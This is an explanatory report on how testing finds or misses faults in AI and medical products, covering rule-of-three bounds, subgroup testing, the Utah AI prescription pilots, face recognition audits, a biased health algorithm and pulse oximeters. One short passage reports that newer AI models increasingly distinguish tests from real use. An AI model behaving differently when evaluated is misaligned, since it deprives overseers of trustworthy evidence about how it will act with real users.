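The pilot is a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens as results come in. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians check only a sample. ABC News, in *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quotes the company as saying that two physicians review each case in the first stage and that the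 sample in the third is 10% of each month's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage and weekly sampling in the third.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3%. If there are still none by the 500th patient, the bound falls to 0.6%. That would be reassuring for a low-risk treatment, but it is an average over all patients. If 50 of the 500 had dark skin, flawless results for them would give a bound of 6%, ten times as high. The real number may be smaller, because only about 2% of Utah's residents are Black. A representative group of 500 patients would include about ten Black people, and ten flawless prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better than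 3/*n* for groups this small.)

The pilot also does not require flawless results. According to ABC News, moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the 95% target, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. If the state applies the target only to patients overall, the system could be wrong for five of the ten patients with the darkest skin and still move to the next stage.

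A physician can disagree with an AI system without the system being wrong. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. Some of the first disagreements were apparently matters of judgement, so testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can bound the failure rate.

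Doctronic's stages are larger than Nolla's. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists 250 patients with review in real time and another 1,000 with review afterwards. About three months after launch, physicians still had to authorise every renewal and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state and the company had agreed to collect basic safety data first and to look at effects on particular groups of patients later. That order makes sense while each group has few patients, but a difference between groups could go unmeasured in the early stages, when physicians are checking every case.

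How much a staged release reveals depends on the size of each stage. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, the first 100 cases would have a 39% chance of including at least one, and the first 500 would have a 92% chance. If the rate were one in 1,000 and the system wrote 10,000 prescriptions in the third stage, about ten patients would receive a harmful one, and a 10% sample would have a 63% chance of including any of them. Nolla's physicians also review every case in which a patient reports a side effect. This helps when a cream burns the skin, but a patient whose cream is too weak may just conclude that acne treatment doesn't work.

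Utah has kept some of the incentives for care that come from liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm that the system causes. It also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

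### Rare faults and many users

Some faults are too rare for any pilot of this size. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. In 10,000 test conversations, the chance of seeing the fault even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A bad answer that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 1,200 times in 1.2 billion conversations with the public. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3 million random test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a person or an automated check would have to recognise it among millions of good answers.

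Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, published the classic measurement of this pattern in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He used IBM's records of software faults to estimate how often each fault would cause trouble for a single customer. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear, on average, only once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. A small number of common faults caused much of the trouble, and customers ran into those early.

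A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about twice a year among 10,000 machines. If a program contains 1,000 such faults, those machines will have about 2,000 problems a year in total, even though a tester would have been unlikely to find any particular fault. Adams pointed out that fixes introduce new errors, and concluded that once software had been in use for a long time, the typical customer did better to wait for most of the remaining faults to cause trouble than to install every fix in advance.

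The faults he studied were mostly ordinary programming errors, and the estimates depend on a model of how often they recur. But the same arithmetic applies to any product with many users and many rare ways to fail.

Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on areas where they suspect a problem. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only when someone asks about mixing two particular medicines. One conversation in 10,000 is about this, and the chatbot fails in one in 100 of those. A tester who suspected the problem could find it with about 300 conversations on that topic, instead of 3 million chosen at random. Whether testers could have found a rare fault before release therefore depends partly on whether someone had reason to look in the right place.

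### Why a larger test can miss the same fault

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use. When they are not, adding more of the same cases lowers the bound on the failure rate for people like those tested but gives no information about anyone else.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that AI companies test their systems with an imagined typical adult in mind. The staff who try to provoke bad behaviour from a system before release are mostly adult technical professionals, who may recognise a dangerous or manipulative answer when a child would not. Williams and Scurrell blame this approach for a 2021 incident in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and for many other harms, including an insurer's alleged use of algorithms to deny care to elderly patients. The insurance example fits their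 argument poorly, because those patients were not the system's users and better tests with older users would not have helped them.

Testing every group separately takes many cases, because the number of groups multiplies when testers combine traits. Five racial groups, two sexes and six age bands make 60 subgroups. A company would need 300 cases without an error in each subgroup, or 18,000 in total, to bring the upper bound on each error rate down to 1%. If it spread 1,000 cases evenly, each subgroup would have about 17, and a perfect score in one would leave a bound of about 16%. Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. A tester who looks for a difference in each of the 60, using the usual 5% standard, should expect about three apparent differences that are due to chance. A stricter standard avoids most of these but requires more cases.

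A test can also go out of date after release. Vadlamani and colleagues list several causes: the data a system receives may change, people may change their behaviour in response to its output, and someone may find a new use for it. Their example of a new use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. They also warn that a system and its users can amplify each other's biases. For instance, if employers interview only the applicants a hiring tool recommends, the tool's next version will learn from a record that contains no evidence about the applicants the earlier version rejected.

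Two models can get the same score on a test and behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The models in each set did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that identified skin conditions from photographs also differed in accuracy on particular skin types, even though their overall accuracy was similar.

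Many different rules can fit the same data. A model may learn to recognise a disease by the shape of a lesion or by its contrast with light skin, and if nearly all the test photos show light skin, both rules will get the same score. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which rule the model learns. Testing on photos of dark skin would separate the two rules, but testing on more photos of the same kind would not, so the remedy is to test for the particular property that matters. The models in the study are now old, but the problem does not depend on model size.

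*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a similar gap in tests of hiring bias. The researchers asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide which job applicants to interview, and compared the results by race and sex. In a simple version of the task, with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little or no bias. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the opposite of the bias many people would have looked for. The models' written reasoning contained no sign that race or sex had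 played a part.

The researchers largely removed the bias by finding the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex, and neutralising them while the model ran. The bias could also have been found before release. The simple test missed it because it left out companies' careers pages, which employers would routinely include. Those pages are public, so anyone who thought of adding them to the test could have done so.

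Vadlamani and colleagues also note that companies can design a product to do well on a test, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests of its diesel cars. Newer AI models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so their behaviour in a test may not reliably predict their behaviour in use.

### A comparison with medicine

Testing before release misses some serious problems even with drugs, which US law generally requires makers to put through clinical trials before sale. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) counted the problems that came to light after approval. Of the 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved in that decade, 71 (32%) later had at least one safety event. The 123 events comprised 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind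 on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

The size of the trials explains part of this. Downing and colleagues note that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even if none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 0.3% by the rule of three, which would be 3,000 people if a million took the drug. The study counts only drugs that passed these trials, so it does not measure how many unsafe drugs the trials stopped, and only three of the drugs it counts were withdrawn from the market. Still, it shows that required, expensive and closely regulated testing misses a good deal. Some of the later discoveries were avoidable, since safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated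 pathway, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit.

Medical devices that use AI often reach the market with less evidence, many because they resemble a device already on sale and so usually need no clinical trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalled devices had often gone on sale without any published test on patients.

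Faults that appear so soon are less likely to be rare or slow to develop, so a modest trial could probably have found some of them. The evidence for this is indirect. Recalls depend on someone noticing a fault, and a widely used device gives people more chances to notice, so recall counts partly reflect use. Neither study measured differences between racial groups. Monitoring is also limited. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring their performance after release.

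The Utah acne pilot may test where these rules apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Racial biases that a test can find

A racial bias that shows up as a large difference in error rates is much easier to find than a one-in-a-million failure, because it affects a sizeable share of the group. A standard formula gives the number of cases a tester needs from each of two groups, with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

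*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 7.85 in the formula, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard. If a product is wrong on 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the tester needs 196 cases per group, or about 400 in all. Testing the invented face-matching tool, which was wrong on 20% of Black women and 1% of everyone else, would take even fewer, and the 50 photos of Black women in its original test set were already enough to reveal the problem.

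Testers have to choose their cases well. If 5% of the public belongs to a group, finding 196 of its members would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. Recruiting equal numbers from each group is cheaper. Testers should also test each group under the same conditions, or they could mistake the effect of different lighting for a difference in how the product treats dark skin.

Some errors are rare in every group but still easy to study. If the rate of false matches between strangers' faces is 0.003% in one group and 0.03% in another, the formula gives a sample size of about 36,000 comparisons per group. A face recognition test can compare every photo with every other, so 300 people yield 44,850 pairs. These pairs are not fully independent, because each person appears in 299 of them, so a careful tester would want more people. The test would still cost much less than a clinical trial.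 Tests on this scale can detect large gaps between groups in the accuracy of face recognition and of pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate oxygen in the blood.

Testers can check a hiring tool for bias by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the decisions, even though nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. Detecting a 12-point difference, such as 50% against 62%, would take about 265 CVs per group if the CVs were unrelated, and usually fewer if each one appears under both names. Before the acne system is used on any patient, dermatologists could similarly compare its recommendations with their own on a few hundred existing photographs, half of them of dark skin.

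Detecting smaller differences requires much larger tests. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases per group. That is manageable for software that can process stored photos, but it would be a very large trial if each case were a patient. The same difference in a small subgroup, such as older Native American women, may be impossible to detect until a product has many users.

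Other biases depend on how people use a product after they buy it. A face recognition tool could have equal error rates for every group and still put more innocent Black people under suspicion, if the police search for suspects more often in Black neighbourhoods. Testing the tool on more photos would not reveal that, but records of the searches could after release.

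## What outside tests of products in use have found

Much of what the public knows about racial bias in technology comes from outsiders who tested products already on sale. Broussard (2023), a writer who has consulted for an auditing firm, says that journalists, lawyers or watchdog groups usually start such tests.

One person's bad experience rarely shows whether a product is biased. In 2021 Sujin Kim took an entrance exam at home while applying to graduate schools, and the company that ran the exam withheld her scores over a problem with her photos, which face recognition software had checked. Kim thought her face might have been partly out of the frame, while Broussard suspected racial bias in the software. Either could have been right, and to find out, someone would have to compare the software's error rates on many people from each group.

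### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a test like this in 2017, published as *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman, which is a different task from recognising who the person is. Existing benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each photo by skin type and sex. About a fifth of the photos showed darker-skinned women.

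Microsoft's, Face++'s and IBM's products all classified the gender of lighter-skinned men correctly at least 99% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft's product, 34.5% for Face++'s and 34.7% for IBM's.

An older benchmark, IJB-A, could have made Microsoft's product look more accurate. The product was right on 93.7% of the photos in the new benchmark. With the same error rates for each group, it would have scored about 98% if the photos had shown the same mix of people as IJB-A.

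Microsoft had opened its face analysis tools to outside developers in 2015, about two years before the test. A small check could have found the fault before then. By the formula for comparing two groups, about 30 photos per group are enough to detect a gap between error rates of 0% and 20.8%. The photos of politicians were on public websites, and a few people could have labelled them. The study can't show whether anyone at the three companies had looked for the fault.

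### Whether naming companies made them improve

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same benchmark, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM.

They also tested products from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. Kairos's product was wrong on 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Amazon's, which had been on sale for less than two years, was wrong on 31.4% of them and on none of the lighter-skinned men.

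A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the follow-up does not prove that public criticism made the first three companies fix their products. Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once. If Amazon's error rate had been 45% in 2017, for example, it would have improved by almost 14 percentage points without the company being named, and much of the improvement at the other companies might have happened anyway. The named companies were also not chosen at random. Microsoft and IBM may have had more staff to spare for the problem than Kairos did. A company could also have tuned its product to photos like those in the benchmark, in which case its results on other people would have improved less.

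There is some evidence that the criticism contributed to the improvements. They came within months of publication and were largest for the group that the study had singled out. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that it had changed its training data and testing so that the product would work comparably well across skin tones and sexes. The Federation of American Scientists also attributes Microsoft's improvement to more balanced data. This makes a causal link plausible for Microsoft, but a stronger study would choose at random which companies to name, and measure both named and unnamed companies before and after.

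The follow-up is better evidence that the earlier error rates were not the best that the technology of the time could do, because three companies greatly reduced theirs in little more than a year.

### A test with a disputed setting

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, tested how accurately Amazon's product matched faces. It used the product to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The product matched 28 members with someone else's arrest photo. Nearly 40% of those 28 members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. The ACLU reported that the test cost $12.33.

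Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suited tasks like finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. It also suggested that the gallery might have contained too many people of colour, which would have skewed the results. The ACLU answered that a product that is inaccurate at its default setting and comes with little guidance is dangerous in itself.

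A higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, so 28 is a poor estimate of how many a careful police force would see. But a buyer who keeps the default setting would get the ACLU's result. The evidence of a racial difference is weaker, because it rests on about 11 false matches where 5 or 6 would have been proportionate, and the racial mix of the gallery may have contributed.

### Face recognition up to 2026

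NIST runs the most thorough tests of face recognition, using photos that the companies never see. In 2019 it reported that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly differed by a factor of less than 3. It has continued to test new products.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best performer at comparing two arrest photos as of March 2026 missed about one true match in 500, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons. But differences between groups have persisted. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's face recognition work, reported that false match rates still depended on sex, age and region of birth for most submitted products. In one product from 2023, the rate was about one in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20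 to 35 and one in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that new products led NIST's latest results but the gaps were similar.

Comparing the groups with the lowest and highest error rates makes the problem look larger than it is for most people. NIST divides its photos into 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). Some of these groups are small, which makes their rates noisy, so averages over many groups are steadier. In data from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found that the ten most accurate products had, on average, 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Women had 4.6 times as many as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as those aged 20 to 35.

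Some of this gap between racial groups may come from the photos. Countries use different cameras and lighting, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can count as a false match even when the software was right. But the gap averaged a factor of 23 across ten products and many groups, which would take a lot of mislabelled photos to explain. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5, though the company has not published the data behind that figure.

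What these rates mean for the public depends on who is in the gallery and whom the users search for. Grother gives an example with two groups. The gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from the other, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 for the smaller group and one in 10 million for the larger. If the users search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, the expected numbers of false matches are:

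Smaller group: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200

Larger group: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

The smaller group makes up a fifth of the gallery and has 96% of the false matches.

NIST measures searches like these directly. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which software searches a gallery of about 350,000 people for photos of about 650,000 people, only some of whom are in the gallery. In its examples, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. In another example, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

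Part of the gap between East Asian and Eastern European women arises because the gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so a search for one has more chances to produce a false match. If the software works as a series of one-to-one comparisons, and most false matches are within a group, East Asian women would still have about 60 times as many false positives per comparison. On the same assumptions, the 19-fold gap for West African women would rise to roughly 50-fold per comparison, because the gallery holds fewer than half as many of them as Eastern European women.

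The example with a factor of three suggests that large gaps are avoidable. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had sent NIST at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their relative gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Training data is one likely reason for the differences between companies. A 2011 study found that Western software did better on white faces and East Asian software on East Asian faces, and Grother notes that some Chinese products have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

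Unlike the other studies here, NIST's tests are free and open to prototypes, so a maker can learn its product's error rates for each group before selling it. Taking part is voluntary, and some makers do not. A good result would not cover every use, because NIST tests differences between groups on fairly good photos. Nobody has a large collection of blurred surveillance pictures labelled with identity and race. A buyer would have to check its own cameras and gallery, which Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, did not do.

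### A health algorithm that predicted cost

All the tests described so far compare a product's answers with the correct ones. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, reports a fault that such a comparison would have missed.

US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Because places are limited, many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose the patients. The software in the study gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered whether to enrol the other patients who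 scored above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. They then simulated a programme that gave places to sicker Black patients below the cut-off ahead of healthier white patients above it. In the simulation, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

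This happened because the developers wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but trained the software to predict which patients would cost the most. Sick people use more care and so cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and the researchers also point to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors treat them differently.

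A test of accuracy would not help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that white patients with four chronic illnesses cost $10,000 a year and equally ill Black patients cost $8,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the white patients higher. If the programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000, it will take only the white patients. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no errors for either group, even if they separated the results by race. The real software was similar, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

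A tester could find the fault only by comparing the scores with something other than cost. A count of chronic illnesses was enough, and the diagnoses were already in the insurance claims. When the researchers reported the fault to the maker, it repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

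The software had been choosing patients for about six years when the study appeared. The maker could evidently have done the comparison earlier, since it did so quickly when asked. An impact assessment might also have caught the problem if it had checked whether equally sick people had the same medical costs. Researchers had documented unequal access to health care in the United States for decades.

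The study is limited because it covers one hospital in detail and its count of chronic illnesses treats mild and severe illnesses alike. To account for severity, the researchers also used measures such as blood pressure and the severity of diabetes, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The count also misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the count understates how sick they are, and the true bias was larger.

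### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that does not, so the device estimates oxygen from the light that gets through. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. If the maker has calibrated the device mainly on people with light skin, it can show a normal reading for a darker-skinned patient who is short of oxygen.

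In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues compared patients' oximeter readings with laboratory blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. They counted how often the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which doctors often consider acceptable. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In older records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

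Doctors used pulse oximeter readings to decide who should get oxygen or a hospital bed, including during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that because oximeters overestimated blood oxygen, doctors were late to recognize, or never recognized, that some Black and Hispanic patients qualified for COVID-19 treatment.

Sjoding and colleagues relied on hospital records, so they used race as a proxy for skin colour, and a patient's oxygen level may have changed between the two measurements. These problems add noise but seem unlikely to triple the rate for one group. Laboratory studies, which take both measurements at the same time in volunteers, found errors in the same direction.

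Hospitals had used pulse oximeters widely since the 1980s, more than three decades before the 2020 study, and researchers had already reported the fault. In 1990 Jubran and Tobin compared oximeter readings with blood tests in patients on ventilators. The readings were off by more than four percentage points in 27% of comparisons for Black patients and 11% for white patients. In 2005 Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus tested three models on about twenty volunteers and found that all three overestimated low oxygen levels in people with dark skin. A check before release would therefore have been small. Makers and regulators could have read about the problem in medical journals after 1990, so the fault in later devices was closer to a known one than to one nobody had looked for.

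US approval rules let these devices through. Like many medical devices that use AI, a new oximeter usually reaches the market because it resembles one already on sale, so it could inherit an old weakness. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended a test on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The maker then calculated one accuracy figure for everybody. For a common type of oximeter this figure, the root mean square error, should be no more than 3 percentage points. (To get it, a tester squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root.)

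Suppose that a device has a root mean square error of 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and 4.5 points on two dark-skinned ones, with equal numbers of readings from each person. The overall figure is

√[(8 × 2² + 2 × 4.5²) / 10] ≈ 2.7

The device passes, although it would fail if the maker reported the dark-skinned volunteers' results separately. With only two such volunteers, the maker also could not tell whether skin colour or something peculiar to those two people caused the difference. A rule that required testers to include dark-skinned people, but not to compare their results with those of other volunteers, did little to reveal the fault.

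The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in 2021, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance that would recommend much larger tests of oximeters sold for medical purposes. Makers would recruit 150 or more volunteers, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, measure skin colour in a standard way, and compare the device's performance across skin tones. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft does not cover the many cheap oximeters sold as wellness products without FDA review.

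### Chatbots and voting

Outside tests of this kind can also find faults unrelated to race. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Overall, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

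Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the website. This objection is reasonable to raise about any outside test, since testers who choose a convenient way into a product may not see what ordinary users see. The nonprofit answered it the right way, by repeating the questions on the website, and said the results were comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

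Chatbots had been in wide use for almost four years by then, though the companies had replaced the underlying models many times. Errors this common are easy to find, because if 14% of answers are wrong, a tester who asks 20 unrelated questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. But a single test before release would not be enough, because states change their rules and deadlines after a model's training ends. A company would have to repeat the test before each election, using each state's official information.

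### When each fault came to light

In the table, the time in use runs to the outside test or, for the health software, to publication.

| Fault | Who found it | Time in use | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ gets darker-skinned women's sex wrong | Buolamwini and Gebru | About 2 years for Microsoft | Error rates by skin type and sex, on as few as 30 photos per group |
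| Amazon's face analysis has the same fault | Raji and Buolamwini | Under 2 years | The same check, using a published benchmark |
| Face recognition produces more false positives for some groups | NIST and earlier researchers | Varies; some products were still prototypes | False positive rates by group, which NIST measures for free |
| Health software passes over sick Black patients | Obermeyer and colleagues | About 6 years | Number of illnesses by race at the same score |
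| Pulse oximeters overstate oxygen in people with dark skin | Jubran and Tobin in 1990; Sjoding and colleagues in 2020 | Under 10 years at the first finding, over 30 at the second | Separate accuracy figures by skin colour, with more than two dark-skinned volunteers |
| Chatbots give wrong voting information | Testers for Innovating for the Public Good | Almost 4 years for ChatGPT, with newer models since | A short list of questions with official answers, repeated before each election |

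In every case in the table, an affordable check could have found the fault before or soon after release. The table can't show whether companies' own tests usually fail, because companies seldom disclose the faults they find and repair before release. Suppose that companies catch 90 of 100 serious faults before release and outsiders later find 5 of the other 10. The published record would contain only those 5 faults. It would look the same if there had been only 10 faults, of which companies caught none and outsiders found 5.

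Occasionally, a fault that a company caught becomes public. Amazon found that a model it had built to score job applications marked down women, because it had learned from the company's past hiring. Amazon abandoned the project, and Reuters made it public in 2018.

Outsiders also choose products that they suspect and have access to. Anyone with a few dollars could send photos to Amazon's software, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's records. Sometimes public or commercial data is enough. Broussard describes a study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found, without the lenders' code, that Black and Latino borrowers paid nearly a tenth of a percentage point more for mortgages between 2008 and 2015. In other cases nobody gets a result. According to a campaigner whom Broussard quotes, an official inspector in Los Angeles concluded in 2019 that the police's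 crime prediction software was too complicated to audit. Broussard thinks that an audit was possible and that the inspector's office probably did not know how to do one. Faults in products like that are also missing from the record, so published cases may understate how many faults there are in products in use. They may also overstate how often companies' tests fail, because outsiders choose products they suspect.

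## Interviews and surveys of the people who build and audit AI systems

Outside tests can show that a company could have found a fault before release, but not why it didn't. Researchers have asked the people who build the products why. Four studies published between 2018 and 2023 describe how companies worked at the time, and some of this has since changed.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, and a survey of 267 practitioners. "Fairness" in this field usually means that a product works equally well for different groups of people and treats them equally well. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes work with 48 people at 12 technology companies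 to design a fairness checklist. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations about "responsible AI", a broader term that also covers issues such as accountability. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies.

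### How teams learn of a fault

Interviewees often told Holstein and colleagues that their teams had learned of serious faults from customers' complaints or the press. A software engineer working on image classification said that you put the model out and "then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, although the same companies looked for security flaws in advance.

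The researchers asked roughly 170 of the survey's respondents whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem in its products. Nearly half said yes, and 80% of the others thought there might be problems they had not detected, so about 90% had found or suspected a problem. Yet only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

One team designed test photos to reveal possible biases and found that its image-captioning software often labelled female doctors as nurses. But a team can test only for problems its members think of. A developer on the same team recalled customers complaining that a product recognised celebrities from some countries and not others. Nobody on the team knew what the unrecognised celebrities looked like, so they could not easily choose photos to fix the problem. A researcher working on chatbots said that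 user tests involved 8 or 10 people at a time, too few to represent everybody.

Complaints are also hard to interpret, because a single one may be the first sign of a widespread fault or an isolated error. A manager of a translation product said that a hundred examples of the same mistake would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it.

### Missing data on race

Measuring results for each subgroup usually requires knowing who belongs to it, and many teams told Holstein and colleagues that they lacked this information. School policies and privacy law typically prevent companies that make products for US schools from collecting each pupil's race. At best they know the racial make-up of a whole school, which is little help if only the gifted pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses,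 but decided against using it. The data scientist who described the tool called it "buggy", and other interviewees worried that such guesses would introduce new biases.

Missing data makes it much harder to monitor a product in use, but it is less of an obstacle to testing before release, when a maker can pay for labelled photos or submit the same CV under different names. It therefore better explains why a company cannot see a disparity in its own records than why the company ran no test at all.

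### Launch dates, usage figures and careers

Product managers usually control a team's time and money, and their bosses judge them on launches. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that teams were friendly to her suggestions but might reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Senior leaders had set the launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. A software engineer told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," and said that competitors were releasing something every week. Economists assume this pressure in their models of races.

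Several ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that teams tended to consult them about fairness after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, acting on a suggestion that could have shaped the design a few months earlier meant delaying the release, which made the staff who suggested it an obstacle.

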